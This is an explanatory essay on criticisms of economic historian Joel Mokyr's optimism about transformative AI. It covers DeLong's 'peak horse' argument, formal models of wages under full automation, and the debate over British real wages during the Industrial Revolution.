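# Criticisms of Joel Mokyr's historical optimism as a guide to transformative AI

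## What does Mokyr conclude from history about AI?

Joel Mokyr is an economic historian at Northwestern University. In his books from *The Lever of Riches* (1990) onwards, he examines why economic growth became normal after the Industrial Revolution, when it had been slow and easily reversed for most of history. He received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (quoted in Nuvolari 2026, *Innovation as economic history*).

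Interviewers have often asked Mokyr about artificial intelligence since the prize, and his answers are mostly hopeful. He says that earlier machines also frightened people, that the worst fears did not come true, and that weak institutions worry him more than AI does. This is a form of historical optimism, which infers that AI will probably turn out well because the benefits of earlier technologies outweighed their harms, or people repaired the harms. The inference matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most of its critics do not mention Mokyr by name, but the economist Brad DeLong does.

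### Why innovation need not run down

Mokyr divides ideas into propositional knowledge, about how nature works (roughly, science), and prescriptive knowledge, about how to do things (roughly, technique). He calls the two together "useful knowledge", a deliberately broad term. Historians had long doubted that the science of Galileo and Newton did much for the early factories. Nuvolari explains that Mokyr accepted much of this, but argued that inventors drew on a far wider stock of knowledge than formal science.

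In Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025), Mokyr uses the steam engine to show how science and technique advance each other. In the seventeenth century, natural philosophers worked out how steam behaves, discovered atmospheric pressure, and showed that a vacuum can exist. Engine builders needed all of this to make a piston move in a cylinder. Engines then advanced beyond what theory could explain. In the nineteenth century, Sadi Carnot, James Joule and Rudolf Clausius developed thermodynamics by studying heat and work, and Rudolf Diesel used it to build a new kind of engine. Mokyr thinks science gained more from the exchange than technique did. Since more science leads to more technique, which leads to more science, the process has no built-in stopping point.

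Growth from other sources eventually levels off. In the text of his Nobel lecture, which the *American Economic Review* printed in July 2026 and the blog Conversable Economist excerpts at length, Mokyr says that capital accumulation, trade and better institutions all suffer from the "curse of concavity", meaning that each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. Once trading costs are close to zero, for example, cutting them again gains almost nothing, and a country that already has good courts and markets gets little from improving them. Technological progress can escape these diminishing returns, but only if scientific understanding keeps advancing.

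In Mokyr's view, a narrow epistemic base did much to hold back the world before 1750. People used techniques that worked, but could not explain why they worked. Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, describes "mining without geology" and medicine without microbiology. People invented things by luck or long trial and error, but had little knowledge to guide improvements. Mokyr does not attribute all later progress to science. Cotton machinery needed hardly any, and the railway pioneer George Stephenson had little or no formal training.

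### The dispute with Robert Gordon

Mokyr's best-known opponent is his Northwestern colleague Robert Gordon, who wrote *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. Gordon holds that inventors have already picked most of the low-hanging fruit, such as running water, and that future inventions will cost more, change less and fail to offset "headwinds" like an ageing population. Mokyr answers that science builds taller ladders, that the best fruit may hang near the top, and that the tree is still growing. Their disagreement predates the current wave of AI. In *Is Technological Progress a Thing of the Past?*, Mokyr (2015) described Gordon's position at the Philadelphia Fed in nearly the same words he used in Stockholm ten years later.

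Gordon has evidence on his side. *Will AI drive the next wave of innovation*, the business school CEIBS's summary of a speech Mokyr gave in Shanghai in March 2026, reports that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug that US regulators approve has roughly doubled every nine years since 1950. This trend is known as "Eroom's law" (Moore's law spelled backwards). Measured productivity has also grown weakly since 2006. Mokyr replies that statisticians designed GDP for a "wheat-and-steel economy", so it misses free digital services and many improvements in quality, and misses more of them when innovation is faster. He may well have a point, but it would also prevent him from using these figures as evidence for continued progress, so he has to rely on accounts of particular inventions.

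Opinion on this question has moved Mokyr's way. Luigi Zingales, who had heard Mokyr and Gordon debate in about 2013, told Mokyr in a November 2026 Chicago Booth Review podcast, *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI*, that Mokyr's optimism had turned out to be right. But Gordon feared too little innovation, whereas people who fear AI mostly expect too much of it, too fast. Evidence that Gordon was wrong does not reassure them, and might reasonably make them more nervous. Mokyr saw early that these two kinds of pessimism conflict. In 2017 he complained that one cannot consistently worry both about machines replacing workers and about labour productivity failing to rise.

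### Three old anxieties

In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth discuss fears of both too much technology and too little. They trace three anxieties from the late eighteenth century to the Great Depression before turning to the present.

The first anxiety is about jobs, and economists disagreed about it from the start. James Steuart wrote in 1767 that machines would put people out of work only if they were introduced very suddenly, and then only temporarily. David Ricardo changed his mind in 1821 and conceded that machinery could make part of the population redundant. Mokyr and colleagues find no large-scale technological unemployment (lasting joblessness caused by machines replacing workers) in the Industrial Revolution. They grant that factories wiped out whole trades and that, by many estimates, wages took longer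 than a working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

Mokyr and his co-authors sound less sure about the present. They call it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different and that large parts of the labour market will be dislocated, because future machines may be able, at least in part, to reason, read and hear, which earlier machines could not do. Five pages later they judge permanent mass unemployment highly unlikely. The two statements are compatible, since an upheaval can be both severe and temporary, but the argument connecting them is fairly thin. They invoke comparative advantage, the principle that even a party who is worse at everything still has something useful to trade, and point out that nobody can foresee the occupations of 2050. They also warn that if Ricardo could be so wrong about machinery, modern economists should be careful about predicting the end of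 work. That is fair, but economists should be just as careful about predicting that work will survive.

Another long-standing fear was that machines degrade work. Adam Smith thought that a lifetime of a few simple operations made people stupid, and critics of the early mills complained of fines, locked gates and the factory bell. In modern versions of the fear, such as Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), having no work at all dehumanises people. Mokyr and colleagues doubt that a general loss of meaning will follow. They argue that attitudes to work may be cultural rather than innate, and that annual hours per worker in the rich western economies fell by about half between 1870 and 1998, from roughly 2,950 to 1,500. Good entertainment now costs almost nothing. They are less optimistic about how evenly free time is spread, because Americans without a high-school education gained almost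 ten hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, while college graduates gained less than one. They also expect jobs to drift back towards pre-factory patterns, with looser hours and more work at home. This suits some people, but others have to phone a shop each morning to find out whether they have work that day.

The remaining anxiety, which Gordon holds, is that progress will stop. It is also an old one. The physicist Albert Michelson wrote in 1903 that science had already found all its more important fundamental laws. Mokyr and colleagues do not expect progress to end within the next few decades. They argue that old inventions keep creating problems that call for new ones, such as greenhouse gases and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, that competition pushes firms and nations to innovate, and that research tools are improving quickly. For example, sequencing a human genome cost $3 billion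 the first time and about $5,000 by 2013.

Mokyr and his two coauthors end the paper with concessions that people who call him an optimist tend to leave out. They write that the transition may be "disruptively painful" for some. Governments did little for displaced workers in the Industrial Revolution, and the three say public policy will have to reduce the harm this time. Their good outcome depends partly on politics, because they think the state may need to supplement some wages through redistribution and provide food, housing, education and health care as public goods.

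The 2015 paper does not assess the risk of losing control of AI, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Its opening lines mention technology that is "possibly uncontrollable" and cite Langdon Winner's 1977 book on technology out of control, but none of the three anxieties it goes on to examine is about that.

### What Mokyr has said since the prize

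In a Marketplace interview published on 15 October 2025, *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up*, Mokyr rejected the "apocalyptic view" that AI will replace the human race. He called AI another tool for research and said he did not think any of the pessimistic predictions about it would come true. He wished he could say the same about institutions and politics.

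In Aventine's interview, published on 20 November, Mokyr was asked whether this time will be different. He cited the 2015 paper and gave its answer as "basically: No", which is much more definite than "frighteningly plausible". He added that he worries about a shortage of workers, not of jobs. Yet he also said "I don't know what AI is going to do", and compared the question to asking Thomas Newcomen what the steam engine would lead to. He named climate change, public debt and demographic change as existential problems, but did not include AI. He said that AI would not create abundance, but that he would be quite happy if it kept society from deteriorating.

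In Stockholm he was again both hopeful and unsure. In a Nobel Prize interview on 6 December (*Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr*, 2025), he likened AI to the telescope, an instrument that opens up new science. But he also said that the effects of a major invention depend largely on the people who use it, and asked who is going to control and regulate AI. In his Nobel lecture two days later, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), he called AI "a fabulous RA" (research assistant) and cited GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures.

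Mokyr says in the lecture that he cannot be sure, but that "if the patterns of the past hold up", the conditions that made people technologically creative hold with even greater force today. His forecast depends on this claim, which is about the supply of inventions, not whether they will be harmless. When he says near the end that there is "no place for unbridled optimism", he is referring to the future of western industrialised countries, not to AI. The dangers he lists are mostly political: economic nationalism, populism, xenophobia, misinformation, and institutions that adapt too slowly. He also lists technophobia, so for Mokyr some of the people who warn about AI are part of the problem. The printed text calls growth "inevitable if humankind is to cope" with climate change and ageing, but "indispensable" would be more exact, because he goes on to say there is no guarantee that institutions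 will respond in time.

He was gloomier on 6 March 2026, in Freakonomics Radio's *This Is How Progress Happens*. He said that people can misuse AI and probably already do, though it may also be the greatest revolution for science since the printing press. The host asked what today's equivalent of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs might be, and suggested AI, social media or climate change. Mokyr chose nuclear weapons. He said that the last 15 years had tempered his optimism, and that he worries about the growing gap between what people can do and the quality of what they want, particularly among rulers.

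In the podcast with Zingales, released on 10 November 2026, Mokyr calls the investment in AI "something of a speculative bubble", which worries him but does not seem abnormal to him. According to the editors' summary in Chicago Booth Review, he thinks a reckoning is likely but still wants to move faster, because demographic and climate problems are urgent.

### Three claims and one inference

These statements contain three claims with unequal support. The claim that growth can continue is the best supported, with a worked-out theory and some 250 years of evidence behind it. The claim that work will not run out rests on the 2015 paper, which is hesitant about it. The claim that AI is not an existential threat rests on a few remarks in interviews. A reader can accept any one of these and reject the others. An economy in which machines did everything could grow very fast and employ nobody, and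 full employment would not protect anyone from a system that its makers could not switch off.

Written out in steps, the inference from past machines to AI needs something like the following premises:

1. Since about 1750, the benefits of major new technologies have outweighed their harms, or people have repaired the harms.
2. Those technologies took over only part of what people can do, so other work remained, much of it new.
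3. The gains reached most people in the end.
4. When things went wrong, people survived, stayed in control of the technology and had time to adapt their institutions.
5. AI resembles the earlier technologies in these respects.

These premises imply that AI will probably do more good than harm. Mokyr holds premise 5 only conditionally, as the "if" in the lecture shows, and the patterns he means there are patterns of invention. In interviews he goes further and extends them to jobs and disasters.

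Critics who say that AI can replace human thinking accept premise 2 for steam and electricity but deny that it applies to AI. Those who say that the gains may bypass most people for a lifetime, or permanently, dispute premise 3, and history partly supports them. In Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), Mokyr himself says that industrialisation was not obviously good for the people who lived through it, only "very good for their grandchildren". The fear of catastrophe or loss of control challenges premise 4, as does Mokyr's own worry that technology now changes too fast for institutions to keep up.

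## Can AI replace human thinking as no earlier machine did?

The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, are the usual example of a mistaken fear of technology. Mokyr and colleagues point out that many of them were angrier about low wages and working practices than about machinery. Some did fear that machines would impoverish workers, but in the long run this did not happen. The three economists explain that the machines of the time could replace only "a limited number of human activities" and raised demand for the others. Mills needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products also created industries, so a handloom weaver's child could become a telegraph operator.

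If people kept their value because machines could do only part of what people do, that is no reason to expect them to keep it once a machine can do all of it. Mokyr and his co-authors see this problem, which is why they find it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different. But they also recall earlier false alarms. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader who expected that within thirty years 2% of the world's workforce could produce everything people wanted. The forecast was badly wrong about how soon machines would be able to do the work, but that is little evidence about what happens to wages once they can.

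### DeLong's horses

Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, responded to the paper in September 2015 in an Equitable Growth blog post, *Technological Progress Anxiety*. The World Economic Forum reprinted it as *What would "peak human" look like?* DeLong admired the paper but thought it "fails to wrestle with the major question".

DeLong argues that since the domestication of the horse, people have found substitutes for human backs and thighs, and later for fingers and eyes. He says workers gained more than they lost each time, because every source of power and every tool needed a "cybernetic control mechanism" to keep it on course, and nothing could do that as well as a human brain. Now machines are starting to substitute for brains too. DeLong thinks this leaves people with their smiles and whatever brainwork computers cannot yet do. His one hope is that machines will cut the prices of goods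 faster than they cut the value of the median worker's labour.

DeLong then attacks the standard argument that displaced workers will find new jobs. According to that argument, firms adopt a machine only if it lowers their costs. Prices then fall, customers spend the savings on other things, and somebody has to make those things. DeLong objects that all of this applies equally well to horses. A century ago, one could have written that "most horses will still have useful tasks to perform", which is nearly what Mokyr and his co-authors write about workers.

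Working from memory, DeLong correctly dated "peak horse" in America to the 1910s. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. Csorba (1959) found in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a US Department of Agriculture report, that about 40% of the animals that disappeared from farms between 1948 and 1958 were slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

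Tractors replaced horses on American farms even as the farms' total pulling power grew. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the draft power available rose more than four and a half times between 1910 and 1960, by which time tractors supplied 97% of it. Tractors took over horses' tasks gradually. The first petrol tractors could plough but could not work between rows of growing crops, so farmers kept horses for that and for hauling. The Farmall tractor of 1924 could cultivate row crops, and rubber tyres made tractors better at hauling in the 1930s. In 1940 nearly a fifth of farms still had both horses and tractors.

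Csorba reports that about 85% of the horses and mules still on farms in 1956 did at least one day of farm work that year. But two-thirds of the farms that worked them did so for fewer than ten days, and feeding a farm horse for a year took about three acres of cropland.

The horse comparison shows that the standard argument is incomplete, though it does not prove that people will lose their work as horses did. Money saved by using a machine will be spent elsewhere, but not necessarily on the kind of labour that the machine displaced.

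### What the last human task is worth

Wages can rise for a long time under automation and then fall, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a product sells for $300 and takes ten tasks of one hour each. People do all ten and there are no other costs, so an hour of work earns $30. AI then learns to do nine of the tasks for $4 each, or $36 in total. That leaves up to $264 for the person who does the tenth, as long as the price holds. The tenth is a bottleneck task, meaning that production requires it and machines cannot yet do it. In practice the gain would be smaller, because competition would lower the price and workers displaced from the other nine tasks would seek work on the tenth. An economic historian who watched AI take over the first nine tasks would have seen hourly pay rise at every step. But once AI can also do the tenth for $4, no employer will pay a person more than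 that for any of the tasks.

Mokyr and his co-authors rely on comparative advantage to rule out an end to work. They call it "nonsensical" to suppose that computers and robots could have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in every activity. They are right by definition, because someone who is worse at everything must still be least bad at something. But machines could have an absolute advantage in everything without contradiction, and that would be enough to push wages down. Suppose the tenth task costs the AI $12 instead of $4. People would then do best to specialise in that task, where they have a comparative advantage, and could earn up to $12 an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that people can find work at some wage, but not that they can live on it, just as ten days of ploughing a year did not pay for a horse.

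Whether a wage of $4 an hour is a disaster depends on prices. If the product's price falls to the AI's total cost of $40, an hour's pay buys a tenth of it, just as $30 did when the price was $300. The worker is far worse off than when only people could do the tenth task. They can still buy as much of the product as before AI arrived, but their rent may not fall in the same way.

### Two models of wages under full automation

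Economists have expressed this reasoning in formal models. The two below are about wages in general and do not address Mokyr, but they show under what conditions the old pattern would continue or end.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all human work into very small, unchanging tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. By AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can do every task people can do. Machines master the tasks in order of difficulty. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest, and on any task that machines have mastered a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour. Let *K* be the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. Labour earns more than capital only while

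*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ).

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the wage falls to what a machine earns once machines can do more than 10/11 of the tasks, or about 91%. Too few purely human tasks then remain to occupy everyone, so some people have to work alongside machines on the same tasks. In one of their calculations, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of the tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%. Wages therefore fall before machines can do every task, earlier than in the $300 example.

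Saving counteracts the effect of automation, because more capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Assumption about automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain | Rise indefinitely, while output grows about 2% a year |
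| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Business as usual resembles the past that Mokyr describes. Whether it continues depends largely on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh suggest they may, because the brain's computing capacity is finite. Two centuries of rising wages cannot settle whether such a limit exists, because wages can also rise for a long time in an economy on its way to full automation.

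Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, or "compute", and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy and food, is essential to growth. Other work, perhaps hospitality or live performance, is "supplementary", meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo shows that machines end up doing every kind of essential work. Comparative advantage does not reserve any of it for people, because a fixed number of people on an essential task would hold back an economy that was growing everywhere else. A person's work is then worth the compute it saves. Supplementary work may stay human, but it cannot pay more than this either, or machines would take it over. Wages remain above zero but stop keeping up with output, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

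That limit could be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all existing computers together can perform about 10^21. On those figures, the world's computers match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The comparison is rough, though, because AI may need far less computation than a brain for the same job.

Restrepo also finds that if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as before, because any group of workers could otherwise withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This offers limited reassurance, because the comparison is with an economy in which computers do no work, and wages could still fall a long way from a peak reached during the transition. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals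 the wage with no automation at the same level of technology, so the collapse in wages wipes out everything that automation had added to pay.

Workers in the zone without AI would also have to outbid the AI economy for the land and energy they need. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply that earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Restrepo expects the problem to be limited, because AI would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land. By contrast, the American cropland used to feed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, according to Olmstead and Rhode, as farmers switched it to crops for people.

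### How close AI is

DeLong's argument depends on whether machines can keep themselves on course. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures something close to this by estimating the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the record as 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts surveyed by the institute had given a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. Models have improved further since then.

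Programming is only one occupation, and it suits AI well because a computer can often check the result. Even so, a machine that works through hours of expert reasoning without help is doing something no machine of the Luddites' day could do. It is still unclear how much other human work AI will be able to do, and when.

The same survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a date of 2047.

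These dates are for less than full automation. A system that met the definition could leave a tenth of the tasks in each occupation to people, which is roughly the stage in the $300 example when an hour of human work is most valuable. Few employers would replace a worker with a machine that cost five times as much, although the price might soon fall. The definition also leaves out physical work.

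The experts do not clearly side with Mokyr or with DeLong. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity did, which would fit Mokyr's comparisons well. They gave another 35% chance that it will matter on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans.

### Mokyr's replies

Mokyr responded to fears about jobs by telling Aventine in November 2025 that workers are becoming scarce. Populations are ageing, and people work far fewer hours over a lifetime than they did a century ago. For thirty or forty years women's entry into paid work made up the shortfall, but he thinks that source of workers is exhausted.

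In Korinek and Suh's model, a smaller workforce does help, because each worker then has more capital. With four units of capital per worker, labour stops being scarce once machines can do 80% of tasks. If the workforce halves, labour stays scarce until machines can do 89%. But no shortage can keep labour scarce once machines can do every task, and an employer who can get the work done by AI for $4 will not pay more because people are hard to find. Mokyr also hopes that AI will ease the problems of an ageing society, but the more it does so by filling vacancies, the less the shortage protects wages. His reply is strong if AI advances slowly or remains poor at physical work such as nursing, but it does not answer someone who expects AI to do everything.

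Mokyr also told Aventine that the economy keeps creating jobs nobody could have imagined. His grandmother in 1910 would not have had "the foggiest clue" what a video game designer was. This is true, and forecasters tend to forget it. But people got the new jobs of the past because the work needed human brains. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. An AI that could already do each of these could do the new job from the start, or once enough compute was available.

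The combines, corn pickers and balers that spread after the Second World War created new pulling work, but tractors did it better than horses. AI could likewise take the new jobs that no one has yet imagined. Mokyr's reply holds only if some of those jobs need abilities that AI still lacks, or if customers insist on a person. That is possible, but counting on it amounts to betting on Korinek and Suh's endless tail of hard tasks.

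Mokyr's view of AI as a research tool holds up better, though it does not show that people will still be needed. A telescope needs an astronomer, but in Restrepo's model AI can also do all the scientific work, and technology then advances with the supply of compute instead of the number of scientists. Workers could still benefit, because when machines automate research in Korinek and Suh's model, technology improves so fast that wages start rising again even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh warn that fixed inputs such as minerals would probably slow this down eventually, and their model does not combine automated research with fixed inputs. The most hopeful case for wages under full automation therefore depends on the growth of useful knowledge, Mokyr's own subject, but no longer requires people to produce that knowledge.

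### How people differ from horses

People may prefer to be served by people. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that a society might keep human even when machines could do them, such as those of priests and judges. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing. But in a simulation where a government holds back automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have.

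The preference for humans over machines may also weaken. Korinek and Suh doubt that people would put up with biased human judges if machines were demonstrably fairer, and Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Horses have benefited from a preference of this kind. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the United States had 5.3 million horses in 1999, nearly all kept for recreation.

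Unlike horses, people can also own property and vote. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT make this argument in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, which DeLong (2015) quotes in *Must-Read*. They argue that people with capital stay economically important even if nobody needs their labour, and that voters can choose policies that keep them from being displaced as horses were. They concede that capital ownership has always been very uneven and has recently become more so. DeLong's question in September had been about people who own no property, who have only the vote to protect them.

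## Who gains, who loses, and for how long?

Even if new work always appears, it may not go to the people who lost the old work, and a transition that ends well on average can still ruin those who live through it. Critics who make this argument need not dispute Mokyr's history, since he agrees that industrialisation mainly benefited the grandchildren of the people who experienced it. They doubt that this history should give much comfort to someone alive today.

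Mokyr and two colleagues supply much of the evidence for this objection in their 2015 paper. They cite the economic historian Charles Feinstein, who estimated that British wages, adjusted for prices, hardly rose before 1815 and by the mid-1850s were less than 30% above their 1780s level, which is growth of under 0.4% a year. Mokyr's own 1988 study found that consumption grew by well under half a percent a year between the late 1810s and the late 1840s, with most of the growth towards the end. The three economists add that the evidence for the pessimists has grown stronger. They quote the historian Hans-Joachim Voth, who thought workers got their modest gains in return for "longer hours of more intensive work" in more dangerous workplaces. They therefore admit that the gains may have taken longer than a working lifetime to arrive.

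The handloom weavers did much worse than the average. Machines took over spinning first, and the cheap yarn made weavers busier than ever. Then power looms took over weaving too. Mokyr and colleagues write that factories wiped out the handloom weavers and frame knitters quite rapidly after 1815, and that the real incomes of most people working at home fell while factory wages rose. They call the transition "by and large a one-generation affair", but it lasted for the weavers' working lives. The weavers could do little to resist. Parliament refused them a minimum wage in 1808, and the law banned trade unions until 1824.

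### Engels' pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares British wages with output per worker. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described the poverty of English workers. The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and the average real wage did not grow. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45 before average pay began to rise.

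Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%. He attributes this to a shortage of capital. The new technology needed a lot of it, so the rate of profit roughly doubled. Owners reinvested part of their profits, and by about 1850 the stock of capital had caught up with what the technology required. Wages then rose in line with productivity. If Allen is right, the earlier lag in wages was part of how industrial growth worked.

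Bad luck may also have held real wages down. Allen cites a 1976 paper by Mokyr and N. E. Savin for the view that poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars did so by making food expensive. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, then kept food expensive until 1846. If so, machines were less to blame. Allen replies that a simple model of technology and investment reproduces the course of wages without these events.

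### Was there a pause at all?

Other historians think wages rose much faster. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, reports four estimates for the same sixty years, based on different records of pay and prices.

| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | 0.2% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's price index | 18% | 0.3% |
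| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 0.5% |
| Clark | 46.5% | 0.6% |

Crafts also corrects Allen's figure for growth in output per worker from 46% to 39%. Wages therefore grew almost as fast as output per worker on Humphries and Weisdorf's estimate, and faster on Clark's.

Part of the dispute is about how much people worked. Most income series start from daily wages, but nobody knows how many days a year a day-labourer worked. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf avoid this problem by using payments to workers on yearly contracts, and conclude that series based on daily wages understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. They also describe an "Industrious Revolution", in which people worked more, so some of the extra income may have been pay for extra work. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either Clark's or Humphries and Weisdorf's.

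The other part concerns prices. Whether workers lived better depends on their pay relative to the price of what they bought, while whether employers kept a larger share of income depends on pay relative to the price of what the country produced. These two measures of pay diverged in Britain because the price of exports such as cotton cloth was falling fast. Using Feinstein's money wages, Crafts finds that pay measured against the price of what Britain produced rose 65% between 1780 and 1850, while output per worker rose 54%. Labour's share of income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, and profits grew at the expense of landowners. On these figures, factory owners largely did not take labour's share, but what workers could buy with their pay rose only 11.6% in the fifty years after 1770.

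Robert Atkinson heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), he calls the story of a fifty-year wait "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". He criticizes people who use that story to argue against AI, and the piece does not discuss Mokyr.

Atkinson relies on Crafts and on a 1983 article in which Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson found large material gains for workers "after 1820". He does not mention that Feinstein re-examined the question in 1998 and found much slower growth. Gains after 1820 also would not have helped anyone who had started work in 1780. Atkinson blames war debts and bad harvests too, but these would only explain why workers stayed poor. His argument that there was not much new output for anyone to capture is stronger.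 ITIF (2020), summarising Crafts, put the rise from 1770 to 1820 at 12% for wages and 16% for output per worker.

Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of rapid labour-saving progress badly hurting labour's share of income "must look elsewhere". This removes the pessimists' favourite precedent, but it also weakens the optimists' precedent. If productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year until 1830, the early Industrial Revolution can't show what happens to workers when machines replace labour quickly.

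### Why wages rose in the end

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, MIT economists who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, doubt that higher productivity automatically raises wages. Their book *Power and Progress* (2023) criticizes that belief in general, not Mokyr in particular. Employers decide whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add to output, and a machine can reduce that amount while raising average output per worker. In a warehouse where robots do nearly everything, output per employee is very high, but hiring another employee would add little. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages rise when technology also creates new tasks for people, or enough hiring in related industries, and when workers have the power to claim a share of the gains.

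In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), Acemoglu and Johnson think Ricardo probably changed his mind about machinery because of what was happening in the cotton industry, where weavers' real wages failed to rise for decades while the industry became one of Britain's largest. They also cite the historian E. P. Thompson's point that automation pushed people into unhealthy factories, where employers watched them closely and left them little autonomy. Conditions improved later in the nineteenth century, when railways and other industries created new kinds of work and workers gained unions and the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that AI will likewise replace many workers and make the remaining jobs worse.

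The timing of wage growth fits new tasks better than bargaining power as an explanation. In Allen's figures, real wages were already growing by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, as the railways spread. Most urban working men could not vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Bargaining power may help explain the next forty years, when wages grew faster than output per worker.

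Mokyr commented on the book in a short 2023 piece, *Is Technology Our Enemy?*, which Bocconi University republished after the prize (Mokyr, 2025). He says the book highlights one aspect of the problem, which is who decides whether to adopt an invention and whether their interests match those of everyone it affects. He then turns to the unforeseen side effects of inventions, which he thinks have had too little attention. He neither disputes nor discusses the claim about wages. But he says that whoever causes a harmful side effect has no incentive to pay for a remedy, so regulators or courts have to compel them. The same reasoning applies to wages, because a firm that saves money by replacing its staff has no incentive to make up their losses.

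### If employers stop needing workers

Whether investment or bargaining power ended the pause, it ended because employers needed workers. More capital made labour scarce, but in Korinek and Suh's model it does so only while some tasks are left for people. A strike hurts an owner only if production stops, and workers whom AI can replace cannot bargain for wages higher than the AI costs. If AI could do every task, a new pause might never end.

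Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, makes a milder version of this point in an essay quoted in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). He argues that tighter job markets improve wages and conditions because they "give workers options." He therefore wants governments to put full employment ahead of cash payments, and to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

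People without economic leverage can still have political leverage. Pensioners cannot strike, but politicians are wary of cutting their pensions because pensioners vote. But the taxpayers who fund those pensions expect to draw one themselves some day, and the owners of AI would have no such reason to support everybody else. Oil states may be the nearest comparison, since their governments can fund themselves from a resource that needs few workers. Only some of them share the income widely. Norway does, and it was already a democracy with strong unions when it found oil. That is an argument for settling who shares in the gains from AI while employers still need people.

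### Employment so far

Recent American data show weak hiring in some kinds of work, but no general loss of jobs. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the cause is weak hiring rather than layoffs.

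A gap between employment and its earlier trend cannot show what caused it. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) points out that white-collar job cuts began long before AI threatened wider losses.

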